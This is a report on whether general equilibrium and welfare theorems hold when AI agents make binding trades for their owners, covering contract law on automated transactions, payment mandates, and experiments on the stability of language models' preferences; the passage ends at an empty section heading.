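# Market equilibrium theory when autonomous algorithms make binding trades

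## What the classical theory claims and what it assumes about traders

General equilibrium theory explains the prices of all goods together, rather than one market at a time. Its best-known results are about efficiency. Under certain conditions, people who trade only for their own benefit end up dividing goods so that nobody could gain more without making someone else worse off. Economists use these results as a benchmark, and much of the debate over when to regulate markets is about which of the conditions fail.

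Economists developed the theory to describe trade among people and the firms they run. Software now does some of the trading. A company may let a program reorder its stock, and a person may tell an AI agent to find a flight and pay for it. In this report, a delegate is an algorithm that chooses and concludes trades for someone else, and the owner is the person or firm it trades for. A trade is binding when it creates enforceable obligations for the owner, or transfers goods or money, without a further human decision. Whether the theory's efficiency results hold in an economy of delegates depends on what economists assumed about traders, and they added those assumptions at different times.

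### Smith, Walras, and Arrow and Debreu

Adam Smith gave the argument its classic form in 1776. In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he reasoned that nobody can live on the goodwill of others, because everyone needs the help of multitudes and has time to befriend only a few. So people offer each other something in return. The butcher, the brewer and the baker supply dinner because they gain by it. Exchange also leads people to specialise. A hunter who is good at making bows finds that he gets more venison by trading them than by hunting, so he becomes an armourer. Smith remarked that nobody ever saw two dogs agree to swap bones, and he thought that only humans make bargains, probably because only they have reason and speech.

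The "invisible hand" appears much later in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, in a chapter against import restrictions. Smith argued there that a merchant looking for the most profitable use of his capital will tend to keep it at home and put it into the industry whose produce is worth most. He thereby raises the revenue of the whole society without meaning to. He keeps his capital at home partly because he distrusts the people who act for him. An Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon will pay for an extra loading and unloading just to see some of the cargo himself. Smith's trader therefore already had delegates and paid to watch them, a cost that the later mathematics left out.

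Adam Smith had no utility function, which modern economists use to score every possible bundle of goods. *Classical Economics* (Inoua and Smith, 2019), co-written by Vernon Smith, a pioneer of laboratory markets, argues that Adam Smith and his followers started from the most that a person is willing to pay for a good. A buyer only has to compare that sum with the price asked. When goods are short, buyers outbid one another and the price rises; when goods are plentiful, sellers undercut one another and it falls. On this account, utility maximisation and the assumption that everyone takes the price as given arrived with the marginalists of the 1870s, among them William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras. Inoua and Smith want to revive the classical theory, and one need not share their view that its successor is incoherent. But they seem to be right about the dating, since Adam Smith's butcher bargains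 in his own interest without ranking every bundle he might own.

Walras treated all markets at once. The demand for bread depends on the price of butter and on wages, and wages depend in turn on the demand for bread, so no single market can be solved alone. *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) describes his system as a set of simultaneous equations for what consumers demand and what producers supply, with the two equal in every market. Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that such a system has a solution. For example, $x^2=-1$ is one equation in one unknown, and no real number satisfies it. Walras offered only an informal argument that a solution exists. According to a summary in the Econometric Society's account of Arrow's work, the argument was that if prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply and fall elsewhere, the economy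 will grope its way to a balance.

The proof came eighty years later. By then, Abraham Wald had proved that equilibrium exists in a model of production and, separately, in a model of exchange. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu combined production, exchange and consumption in one model and used weaker assumptions than Wald's. Lionel McKenzie proved existence independently. The mathematics was new. HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium* traces it from John von Neumann's work of 1937 through a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to John Nash, who used that theorem in 1950 to prove that games have equilibria. Theorems like Kakutani's guarantee that a suitable mapping leaves at least one point unchanged. In an economy, that point is a set of prices and plans that nobody has a reason to revise.

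Arrow and Debreu treated the efficiency results as well known in their 1954 paper, although economists often cite it for those results too. Arrow had published his proof in 1951 and Debreu had found one independently, according to the HET Website. In 1954 they showed that there are competitive equilibria for the efficiency results to apply to; if there were none, the results would be of little use. They left open whether an economy has only one equilibrium and whether a market would ever reach it.

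### Preferences, prices and equilibrium

A trader's preference relation specifies which of any two bundles the trader would choose over the other, where a bundle is a quantity of every good. Arrow and Debreu treat the same good in two places, or on two dates, as two goods, so an umbrella in London today is a different good from an umbrella in London next March.

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the trader always chooses the available option with the highest number. In symbols, $u(x)\ge u(y)$ exactly when the trader prefers $x$ to $y$ or is indifferent between them. The numbers represent only this ranking, so doubling all of them changes no choice. Some preferences have no utility function. For example, a buyer who always picks the safer of two cars and considers price only to break a tie can rank any two cars, but if safety and price both vary continuously, no utility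 function reproduces the ranking. Arrow and Debreu rule out such cases by assuming continuity, and they note that their colleagues had wrongly thought continuity followed from having a ranking.

Price-taking means treating the market price as something one's own trades cannot change. With that, the central definition can be written down. Let $\omega_i$ be the bundle that trader $i$ owns at the start, $x_i$ the bundle the trader ends up with, and $p$ the list of prices, so that $p\cdot x_i$ is what the bundle costs. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices $p^*$ and bundles $x_i^*$ with two properties:

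- for every trader $i$, the bundle $x_i^*$ maximises $u_i(x_i)$ among all bundles with $p^*\cdot x_i\le p^*\cdot\omega_i$;
- supply equals demand in every market, $\sum_i x_i^*=\sum_i\omega_i$.

In equilibrium, every trader has the best bundle it can afford, and the markets clear. The full model also includes firms, which each choose the production plan with the highest profit at the equilibrium prices $p^*$ and pass that profit to their shareholders. Arrow and Debreu also allow a surplus of a good if its price is zero.

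An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off and no one worse off. This standard is weak. An economy in which one person owns everything meets it if giving anything to the others would make that person worse off.

### An economy with two traders

Two people and two goods are enough to see the definitions at work. Trader A owns 10 units of good 1 and nothing else, and trader B owns 10 units of good 2 and nothing else. Each of them has the utility function

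$$u(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{x_1x_2},$$

so a bundle that lacks one of the goods is worth zero, however much it contains of the other. Before they trade, both traders stand at zero.

Only the relative price matters. Let a unit of good 2 cost 1 and a unit of good 1 cost $p$. Then A has $10p$ to spend and B has 10. With this utility function, a trader would give up good 2 for a little more of good 1 at a rate of $x_2/x_1$. At the best affordable bundle that rate must equal $p$, since otherwise another small trade would help. So $x_2=p\,x_1$, which means that each trader spends half of the budget on each good. A therefore demands 5 units of good 1 and $5p$ of good 2, while B demands $5/p$ of good 1 and 5 of good 2. For good 1, supply equals demand when

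$$5+\frac{5}{p}=10,$$

which gives $p=1$. The market for good 2 clears at the same price. A hands over five units of good 1, B hands over five units of good 2, and each of them ends with five of both and a utility of 5.

In so small an economy one can check efficiency directly. Suppose that someone divides the goods differently and gives A an amount $a$ of good 1 and $b$ of good 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

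$$\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(10-a)(10-b)}\le 10,$$

with equality only when $a=b$. In equilibrium the two utilities already add up to 10, so whatever raises one must lower the other. (Adding them is only a trick for this check. Utilities of different people have no common scale.) The inequality also yields every other efficient division: A holds the same amount of both goods, and B holds the rest.

Price-taking is the questionable step. B spends 5 on good 1 whatever its price. If A noticed this and insisted on a price of 5, A would sell one unit of good 1 for five units of good 2 and keep the other nine. A's utility would rise to about 6.7 and B's would drop to about 2.2. Some of the gain from trade would be lost, because both would be better off if A held 6.8 units of each good and B held 3.2. Economists defend price-taking for large markets, where one seller who holds out barely moves the price.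 Francis Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that the range of possible bargains shrinks to the competitive outcome as the number of traders grows, and mathematicians later proved it.

### The two welfare theorems

According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium $(p^*,x^*)$ is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible division $x$ satisfies $u_i(x_i)\ge u_i(x_i^*)$ for every trader and $u_i(x_i)>u_i(x_i^*)$ for at least one. The proof requires little more than comparing what bundles cost with what traders can spend.

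The second welfare theorem is a converse that holds under further conditions. For any Pareto efficient division $\hat x$, there are prices $p$ and transfers of wealth $T_i$, adding up to zero, such that $\hat x_i$ is the best bundle trader $i$ can buy with $p\cdot\omega_i+T_i$. If society wants A to have eight units of each good and B to have two, it can take six units of good 2 from B, give them to A, and let the two trade. The price is again 1, so A has a budget of 16 and B has a budget of 4, and their trades lead to the intended division. Society can therefore choose the distribution by transferring wealth, without intervening in the trading.

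*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) groups the market conditions under completeness and perfect competition. Markets are complete when people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and effects on third parties. They are perfectly competitive when there are no transaction costs, market power or private information. The theorems also restrict preferences. Non-satiation means that near any bundle there is another that the trader likes better. Convexity means that mixing a bundle with a better one always gives an improvement; increasing returns to scale in production violate the corresponding condition for firms. Arrow and Debreu assume only that no bundle is the best of all, but with convexity this is equivalent to non-satiation, because a small step towards a better bundle is already an improvement.

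| Condition | First theorem | Second theorem | Arrow and Debreu's existence proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | needed | needed | needed |
| A market for everything people care about | needed | needed | needed |
| Non-satiation | needed | needed | needed |
| Continuous, convex preferences | not needed | needed | needed |
| No increasing returns in production | not needed | needed | needed |
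| Every trader has something of value to sell | not needed | needed, after the transfers | needed |
| Government can transfer wealth without distorting choices | not needed | needed | not needed |

These conditions are sufficient for the results, but the results can still hold in an economy that violates one of them. Arrow and Debreu's first existence theorem requires every person to hold some of every good for sale, which they call "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem instead requires every person to be able to supply some useful kind of labour. The two-trader economy has an equilibrium even though it violates the first theorem's requirement, since A owns none of good 2.

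### What the theorems take for granted about a trader

The assumptions in the table all concern markets, technology or the shape of preferences. Using the symbol $u_i$ involves further assumptions, which economists seldom list because they hardly seem worth stating when a person is shopping for herself.

One assumption is that preferences are stable. The function $u_i$ depends only on the bundle, not on the wording of the offer, the order of the options, or when the choice is made. A trader in the model may want ice cream in July and none in January, because those are different goods. But it can't rank the same two bundles one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, because then there would be no single answer to whether a trade had left it better off. People don't fully meet this assumption, and the evidence for AI systems is mixed. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025),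 a chapter for a handbook on the economics of advanced AI, cites experiments in which large language models choose much as a textbook economic agent would, and other work that disputes whether such models have stable preferences at all.

When somebody else does the trading, preferences must also be articulable, meaning that the owner can state them fully enough for the other to act on. Consumers in Arrow and Debreu's model act on their own rankings, so they never have to state them. If the goods in the two-trader economy came only in whole units, from none to ten, there would be 121 possible bundles and 7,260 pairs to compare. A third good would bring the number of pairs to 885,115. The formula $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ ranks all 121 two-good bundles, but real owners have no such formula to provide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the task to writing a contract that covers every contingency, which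 economists have long regarded as impossible in practice. They conclude that a gap between the objective people give an AI system and what they actually value is routine and largely unavoidable.

The theory also assumes that traders maximise, which means finding the best affordable bundle and not just a decent one. Adam Smith needed far less, since his buyer could get by with comparing one price to one valuation. Maximisation is also where algorithms look most promising, because developers build AI systems by optimisation. But in the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh report that GPT-4 Turbo, the top model of 2024 on one set of tests of strategic economic reasoning, scored only 33% better than guessing. Newer models have long since replaced it, so the score is weak evidence about current delegates. Hadfield and Koh's other worry does not depend on the model's skill.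 Even when a system clearly optimises, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

The notation hides an assumption by using the same function $u_i$ to select the bundle in the definition of competitive equilibrium and to evaluate the result in the definition of Pareto efficiency. Let $c_i$ be the function that guides the choice and $w_i$ the welfare of the person who has to live with it. The theorems assume that $c_i=w_i$, meaning that the chooser is the person whose welfare counts. If the two differ, the first theorem still shows that the outcome is efficient as measured by $c_i$, but it establishes nothing about efficiency as measured by $w_i$.

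For human traders, economists have usually defended the identity by asking who else could do the choosing. Smith wrote that every individual, in his local situation, can judge better than any statesman where to put his capital. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, reduce the modern justification to much the same question: if people are not the best judges of their own needs, who is? This argument has force against a government that wants to overrule its citizens, even though people do misjudge their own interests. It has much less force against a delegate, because the owner appointed the delegate and is not being overruled. Smith also trusted the individual because the individual knows the local situation, whereas a delegate has only the information about it that the owner has passed on or the algorithm has inferred.

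The theorems describe rational agents who pursue their own interest. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to these results when the participants are artificial and their goals come from a commercial training process that is itself subject to competition. They argue that agents that research products and check prices on their own remove much of the friction in real markets, which brings those markets closer to Arrow and Debreu's ideal. But a gap remains between what a person wants and what the agent buys. Even if prices stay the same, this gap leaves the owner with a worse bundle of goods. When many agents buy, it may also move prices until they no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this distortion of prices would not occur if every buyer were small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes were independent and averaged out to zero. Their chapter surveys open questions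 and does not measure either the reduction in friction or the effect of the gap.

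## What it means for an algorithm's trade to bind its owner

Under contract law, the owner of an algorithm must usually accept and pay for the purchases the algorithm chooses. This matters to equilibrium theory because, in the classical accounts of how markets reach equilibrium, nobody is bound by a trade made at a non-equilibrium price.

### How a contract forms when no human knows of it

A contract ordinarily needs an offer and an acceptance, but when two programs trade overnight, neither owner knows of any offer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted, addresses this problem. Under Massachusetts's version of the rule, the Legislature's *Section 14*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also contract with a person, for example when a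 shopper clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the sale. The full text in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions* adds that the terms depend on whatever law would otherwise apply to the contract. An automated contract therefore can't be challenged merely because no person reviewed it, but it can still be challenged on other grounds, such as fraud or mistake.

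The Act treats the program as its owner's tool. If a company's computer orders stock when inventory runs low, the order counts as the company's own, just as if an employee had typed it. The law firm Proskauer also starts from the Act in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* when it asks whether an owner must honour a purchase by an AI tool.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL, went further in July 2024 with a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries have to enact before it binds anyone. According to the UN Information Service (2024), the commission meant it for international contracts, including those made by AI systems or between machines. The law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Under article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed it. Article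 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions, and otherwise attributes them to whoever uses the system. An owner cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the owner some protection. The other side may not rely on an action if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the owner did not expect it. How far this protects the owner depends largely on what it means for someone to "know" something about a trade between two programs.

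### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed on when an algorithm's trade is binding. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did almost all the market-making on it, so its software supplied most of the standing offers to buy and sell. On 13 April 2017 the company changed some passwords but overlooked an update to that software, which then lost its feed of outside prices and stopped posting offers. Over the next six days the list of open orders shrank. The exchange used that list to value its customers' positions, and its system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. The system automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

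By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it found too few orders to work from. The market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,092 bitcoin, and the two customers' accounts went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

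Four of the judges held that the trades were binding. The parties had chosen to deal through their programs and had not negotiated a right to review the result, so it made no difference that nobody knew of the trades. Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it, or if the other side ought to have known it and behaved unconscionably. Since both programs were deterministic, the majority examined what the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, knew at any time between writing the code and the trades. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or when he ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from that.

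The trial judge had found that Boonen had not. He wanted the program to keep running when orders were scarce and to protect B2C2 if something strange happened, and he had lowered the fallback price twice. The majority accepted this. It also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of a trade.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen's own reaction answered that question, because when he saw the trades the next morning he emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have allowed the cancellation because both sides recognised the error at once and nobody had argued that outsiders' rights prevented it.

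The majority's rule gives traders certainty, but it assumes that a programmer fixed in advance what the program would do. A delegate built on a language model may respond to the same offer in two different ways, neither of which anyone wrote. Mance's test seems easier to apply to such a delegate because it does not depend on anyone's code. UNCITRAL's article 8 could support either view, because it does not specify when the other side's knowledge counts. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but Boonen did not know before the trades that the exchange was failing and realized it immediately afterwards.

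### What payment schemes record

Payment companies have started by recording in advance what the owner allows. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an "intent mandate" is a tamper-evident, cryptographically signed record of the conditions under which an agent may buy while its owner is away. PayPal's examples of these conditions are a budget, product categories and timing. A "cart mandate" records the owner's final approval of particular items. The later *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a linked payment mandate for the money, each with a receipt. The owner consents on what the AP2 glossary calls a "trusted surface", a secure screen that is not itself an AI agent. A vendor's summary, Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, lists other limits a payment mandate can carry, including permitted payees, a date range and a maximum number of repeat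 purchases.

These records are evidence for a later dispute. AP2's *Core Concepts* describes them as helping payment networks establish fair principles for accountability and dispute resolution, so a mandate does not by itself entitle anyone to a refund. It can support either side. If an owner authorised $150 for shoes and the delegate spent $200, the mandate shows that the delegate exceeded its authority. If the delegate spent $140 on shoes the owner dislikes, it shows that the owner allowed the purchase.

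### Binding trades at the wrong price

Walras avoided such disputes by making no trade binding until prices had cleared every market. Edgeworth let people make provisional contracts before then. Anyone could drop a contract on finding a better one, which he called recontracting, and the contracts became final when nobody could improve on them. If either process reaches equilibrium, traders arrive there with their original holdings, the $\omega_i$ in the definition of competitive equilibrium, unchanged.

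Delegates that make binding trades arrive with something else. In the two-trader economy of the previous section, A starts with ten units of good 1 and B with ten units of good 2, and at the equilibrium price of 1 each ends with five of both. Suppose that, before the market finds this price, B's delegate buys two units of good 1 and pays three units of good 2 for each. Both owners gain from the trade, since a bundle that lacks one good is worth nothing to them, so neither delegate has an obvious reason to refuse. A now holds 8 units of good 1 and 6 of good 2, and B holds 2 and 4. When trading resumes at a price $p$, each owner again spends half the budget on good 1, and that market clears when

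$$\frac{8p+6}{2p}+\frac{2p+4}{2p}=10,$$

which again gives $p=1$. But A's holdings are now worth 14 and B's are worth 6. A ends with seven units of each good and B with three.

| First binding trade (good 1 from A for good 2 from B) | A and B hold afterwards | A and B hold in the end | Final utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) and (5, 5) | 5 and 5 |
| 2 units for 6 | (8, 6) and (2, 4) | (7, 7) and (3, 3) | 7 and 3 |
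| 1 unit for 9 | (9, 9) and (1, 1) | (9, 9) and (1, 1) | 9 and 1 |
| 9 units for 9 | (1, 9) and (9, 1) | (5, 5) and (5, 5) | 5 and 5 |

Every final outcome in the table is Pareto efficient, even the one in which B's delegate pays nine units for one, because the first welfare theorem applies to whatever holdings the traders bring to the last round, however they acquired them. In the second row, B's delegate paid six units of good 2 for goods that the market later priced at two, in effect giving A four units. The second welfare theorem uses transfers like this to reach a distribution that society has chosen, but nobody chose the distribution that results here.

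The price returns to 1 only because A and B have the same tastes. If A always spent three quarters of A's budget on good 1, the equilibrium price would be 2 without the early trade and about 2.17 after it. The price would rise because the early trade makes A richer, and A would spend a larger share on good 1 than B does.

Binding trades also weaken Edgeworth's case for price-taking. In a large market, a seller who asks for three units loses the buyer to a rival who asks for one. But if the buyer's algorithm has already accepted the first offer and the contract is final, the buyer cannot switch to the rival.

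### What resale and cancellation can repair

The last row of the table shows a mistake that further trading can correct. The delegates swap nine units for nine, which is far too many, but because they trade at the equilibrium price, each owner's holdings are still worth 10 and the two can trade four units back. If reselling costs nothing and the goods keep their value, resale can correct a purchase of the wrong goods at the right price, but it can't recover the loss from a purchase at the wrong price. Quoine's customers could have sold their 309 ether at the market rate and recovered only about 12 of the 3,092 bitcoin.

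Time limits resale too, since a seat on Tuesday's flight has no buyers on Wednesday.

Cancellation can correct a wrong price because it restores the original holdings. If a court undid the trade of two units for six, A and B would be back where they started and could trade to five units each. The court could also let the trade stand and order A to return the four excess units of good 2, with the same outcome. Either remedy becomes harder once the goods have been resold. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, and undoing those sales would have affected buyers who had no part in the error. A buyer who can always return the goods also holds an option at the seller's expense, so sellers can be expected to charge for a general right to cancel.

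### What a delegate's purchase reveals about its owner

Economists learn much of what they know about people's preferences from what they buy. If a woman buys tea when coffee costs the same, she presumably prefers tea. But if an algorithm buys the tea for her, an economist learns that she permitted the purchase and that the algorithm's objective favoured tea among the options it considered. Her mandate to the algorithm adds little, since it specifies which purchases are allowed without ranking them.

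Owners cannot state their preferences in full, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add in *The Coasean Singularity*, a companion chapter to Hadfield and Koh's, that agents may misread what owners do state. They expect both problems to grow with the number of things an owner cares about. Someone selling a house wants mainly a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may weigh dozens of features. By the same reasoning, an economist can learn more about a delegate's owner when the delegate sells a house than when it buys one.

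A right of return recovers some of the lost evidence, because an owner who keeps a purchase has at least made a decision about it. Suppose the delegate paid $100 and returning the item would cost the owner $10 in time and postage. If the owner thought about returning it, keeping it shows that they value it at $90 or more. It does not show that they would have chosen it over the other things $100 could buy, which is the comparison the definition of equilibrium requires.

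### Who answers for the delegate

Someone has to pay when a delegate breaks a contract or causes damage. In one arrangement that Hadfield and Koh discuss, every AI agent that enters a transaction would be registered to an identified person or firm, who would be legally accountable for everything the agent did. This resembles UNCITRAL's rule of attribution but extends beyond the contract, where it conflicts with older law. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict product liability has exceptions. When the agent is human, the law also limits the principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. That limit is hard to apply to an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million", and Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will be able to reliably control such an agent. A mandate with a budget and a list of payees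 would help more with an agent that makes purchases than with one that runs a business.

The second arrangement would make the AI agent a legal person, like a corporation, that can sue and be sued and has assets in its own name that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh point out that this requires new rules to make agents hold such assets, which would affect how developers design agents and how efficiently those agents trade.

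If B's delegate were a legal person, its assets would determine who bears a loss. If it had only three units of good 2 and owed a seller six, the seller could collect three, and B would lose no more than B had put into the delegate. The seller would bear the rest of the risk and would presumably ask for security or a higher price. The delegate would also have its own budget, and economists would have to decide whether to count it among the traders whose welfare the theorems are about.

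## Whether AI agents have stable preferences

Classical theory assumes that every trader has one stable ranking of bundles, but an AI agent might choose differently an hour later or when the options appear in another order. Whether the theory's results need such a ranking is a separate question. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether the language models behind most AI agents have a stable ranking at all. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the system experiences anything. Earlier experiments mostly used models that developers have since replaced, so they are now useful mainly for their methods.

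### Four tests of consistency

The oldest test of stable preferences is transitivity, which requires a trader who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C as well. Other traders can exploit an AI agent that chooses C over A instead, through what economists call a money pump. Suppose the agent holds C and will pay a dollar for any swap it favours. A seller offers it B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The agent's owner ends up with the original good and three dollars less. Because each swap is binding, the owner would usually have to pay for all three.

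Shoppers more often divide a budget among goods at given prices, and the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, covers this case. If a trader buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that it likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, the purchase reveals that it likes the first better. A shopping record violates GARP when these comparisons lead round in a circle and at least one of them is strict. Two budgets are enough:

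| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 of good 1, 4 of good 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 4 of good 1, 2 of good 2 | 10 | 8 |

Monday's purchase implies that the delegate prefers Monday's bundle, and Tuesday's implies the opposite. No utility function can produce both choices if the delegate always prefers more to less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it. The experiments below asked models to choose from pairs or short menus, not to divide a budget, so their results are not GARP scores.

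Both tests suppose that the chooser gives the same answer each time. Language models often don't, because they draw each word at random from a probability distribution. For random choosers there is a stricter version of transitivity, which concerns how often each option wins. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of trials in which a model picks $i$ over $j$. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})\quad\text{whenever } p_{ij}\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{jk}\ge\tfrac12.$$

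One test of stable preferences requires a model that picks A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 80% to pick A over C in at least 80%. A model will pass if it gives each option a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the option with the highest total. A model that picks A over C in only 75% of trials fails. Its majority choices still rank the options A, B, C, but no fixed scores with this kind of noise could produce its percentages.

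A delegate that handles money needs more than a ranking of options, so a further test checks whether it gives the same value when asked in different ways. Suppose a delegate estimates that its owner would pay at most $500 for flight A, which costs $360, and at most $400 for flight B, which costs $220. Flight A then leaves the owner $140 better off and flight B $180 better off, so the owner would be indifferent between them if B's price rose by $40. If asked directly how much B's price could rise before the owner stopped preferring it, the delegate should also answer $40.

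### One owner, two valuations

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this last test on six models in July 2026. Each prompt described what a person wanted in a sentence or two, for instance a low fare even if it meant less convenience, then asked one question about a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Sixty questions asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other 240 showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Every model answered all 300 questions 15 times, and the researchers averaged the answers to cancel out most of the randomness.

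They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the averages. Their only economic assumption was that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, and they let each item have any value, whatever its features. Each model took nine tests, covering three kinds of goods with three descriptions of a person for each. Five models failed all nine and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four, so none of the six passed overall.

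| Model | Cross-format checks failed | Cross-format checks that reversed the choice | Path checks failed | Fitting error: flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 68.8% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 38.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
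| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 55.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The cross-format checks repeat the comparison in the flight example for 48 pairs of offers. A perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of them by chance, but these models failed between 41.7% and 87.5%. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the pairs, the answers about single items favoured one offer, the direct comparison favoured the other, and chance could not easily explain either result.

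The fitting error is the part of the answers that even the best possible utility function can't explain, as a share of the prices involved. It is small for flights and apartments and large for hotels. The test design probably explains part of this difference. The hotel test had only three rooms, so three numbers had to fit 23 average answers, whereas the flight test had 19 numbers for 38 answers. The hotel prices also ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night. Yet only one of the 19 reversals across the six models involved hotels, while twelve involved flights. Presumably the hotel offers differed so much that even a big error seldom changed which one was better, while the flight offers were close enough that a small error could.

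The failure counts can't be used to rank the models, since Qwen failed the fewest checks but had the largest error on hotels. Qwen probably failed fewer checks because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which makes an inconsistency harder to establish.

The path checks compare two offers through a third offer in between, rather than directly. If the owner would pay $20 to move from A to M and $30 to move from M to B, moving from A to B should be worth $50. These checks failed less often and rarely reversed a choice. But in a small extra test with four paths, the error grew as the steps became finer. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen; for GPT-5.5, it rose from 5.8% to 11.6%. A delegate that trades up through a long list in small steps could therefore misjudge the value of the whole move by more than a delegate that compares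 the first and last offers directly.

Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. The models answered each question in a fresh session without seeing their earlier answers, and a delegate that could see them might reconcile them. The assumption that only value minus price matters also rules out binding budgets. A tenant who spends half her income on rent may reasonably care more about the next dollar than one who spends a tenth. The question about a single item did not say what happens if the person declines to buy, so a model might have given the going rate for such a flight when the researchers wanted its value to the person. That would be a misreading rather than an unstable preference, though a purchasing program that relied on the answer would make the same bad purchase. Ford and colleagues collected no human data, so they cannot tell which of two conflicting answers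 is closer to what a real person wants.

### Stable rankings and unstable strengths

Rankings are more stable than dollar amounts. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios that differed only in expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The prompt gave no guidance on how much risk to accept, so the choices show each model's default attitude to risk. Each model had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can inspect their internals. For these, Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of each preference directly, using the numerical scores from which the model draws its next word.

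All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever the menu contained one. Eleven models made transitive choices in at least 95.7% of the chains that could reveal a cycle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. Every model was risk-averse, but estimates of their risk aversion differ by a factor of nearly four. An owner who gives no instruction about risk will therefore get a different portfolio depending on which model chooses it.

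The same models did badly on two other tests. In one, both letters stood for the same portfolio, so a consistent chooser would pick each half the time. Nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one of the letters. Buchanan and Foster see no economic consequence in this, since the owner gets the same portfolio either way. But if two sellers offer the same good at the same price, the order of the list may determine which of them makes the sale.

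The remaining test added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and in risk, so its presence should not change how strongly a model favours one of the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. If all of Gemma's comparisons had shifted equally, its score would mean that the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn a preference of 15 to 1 into an even split.

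Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is fairly stable but the intensity of its preferences isn't, and that this instability affects choices only when the options are nearly equal. However, to measure transitivity they showed the model every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels the effect of position. A delegate that reads a list once has no such correction unless its designer builds one in.

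### Cycles and capability

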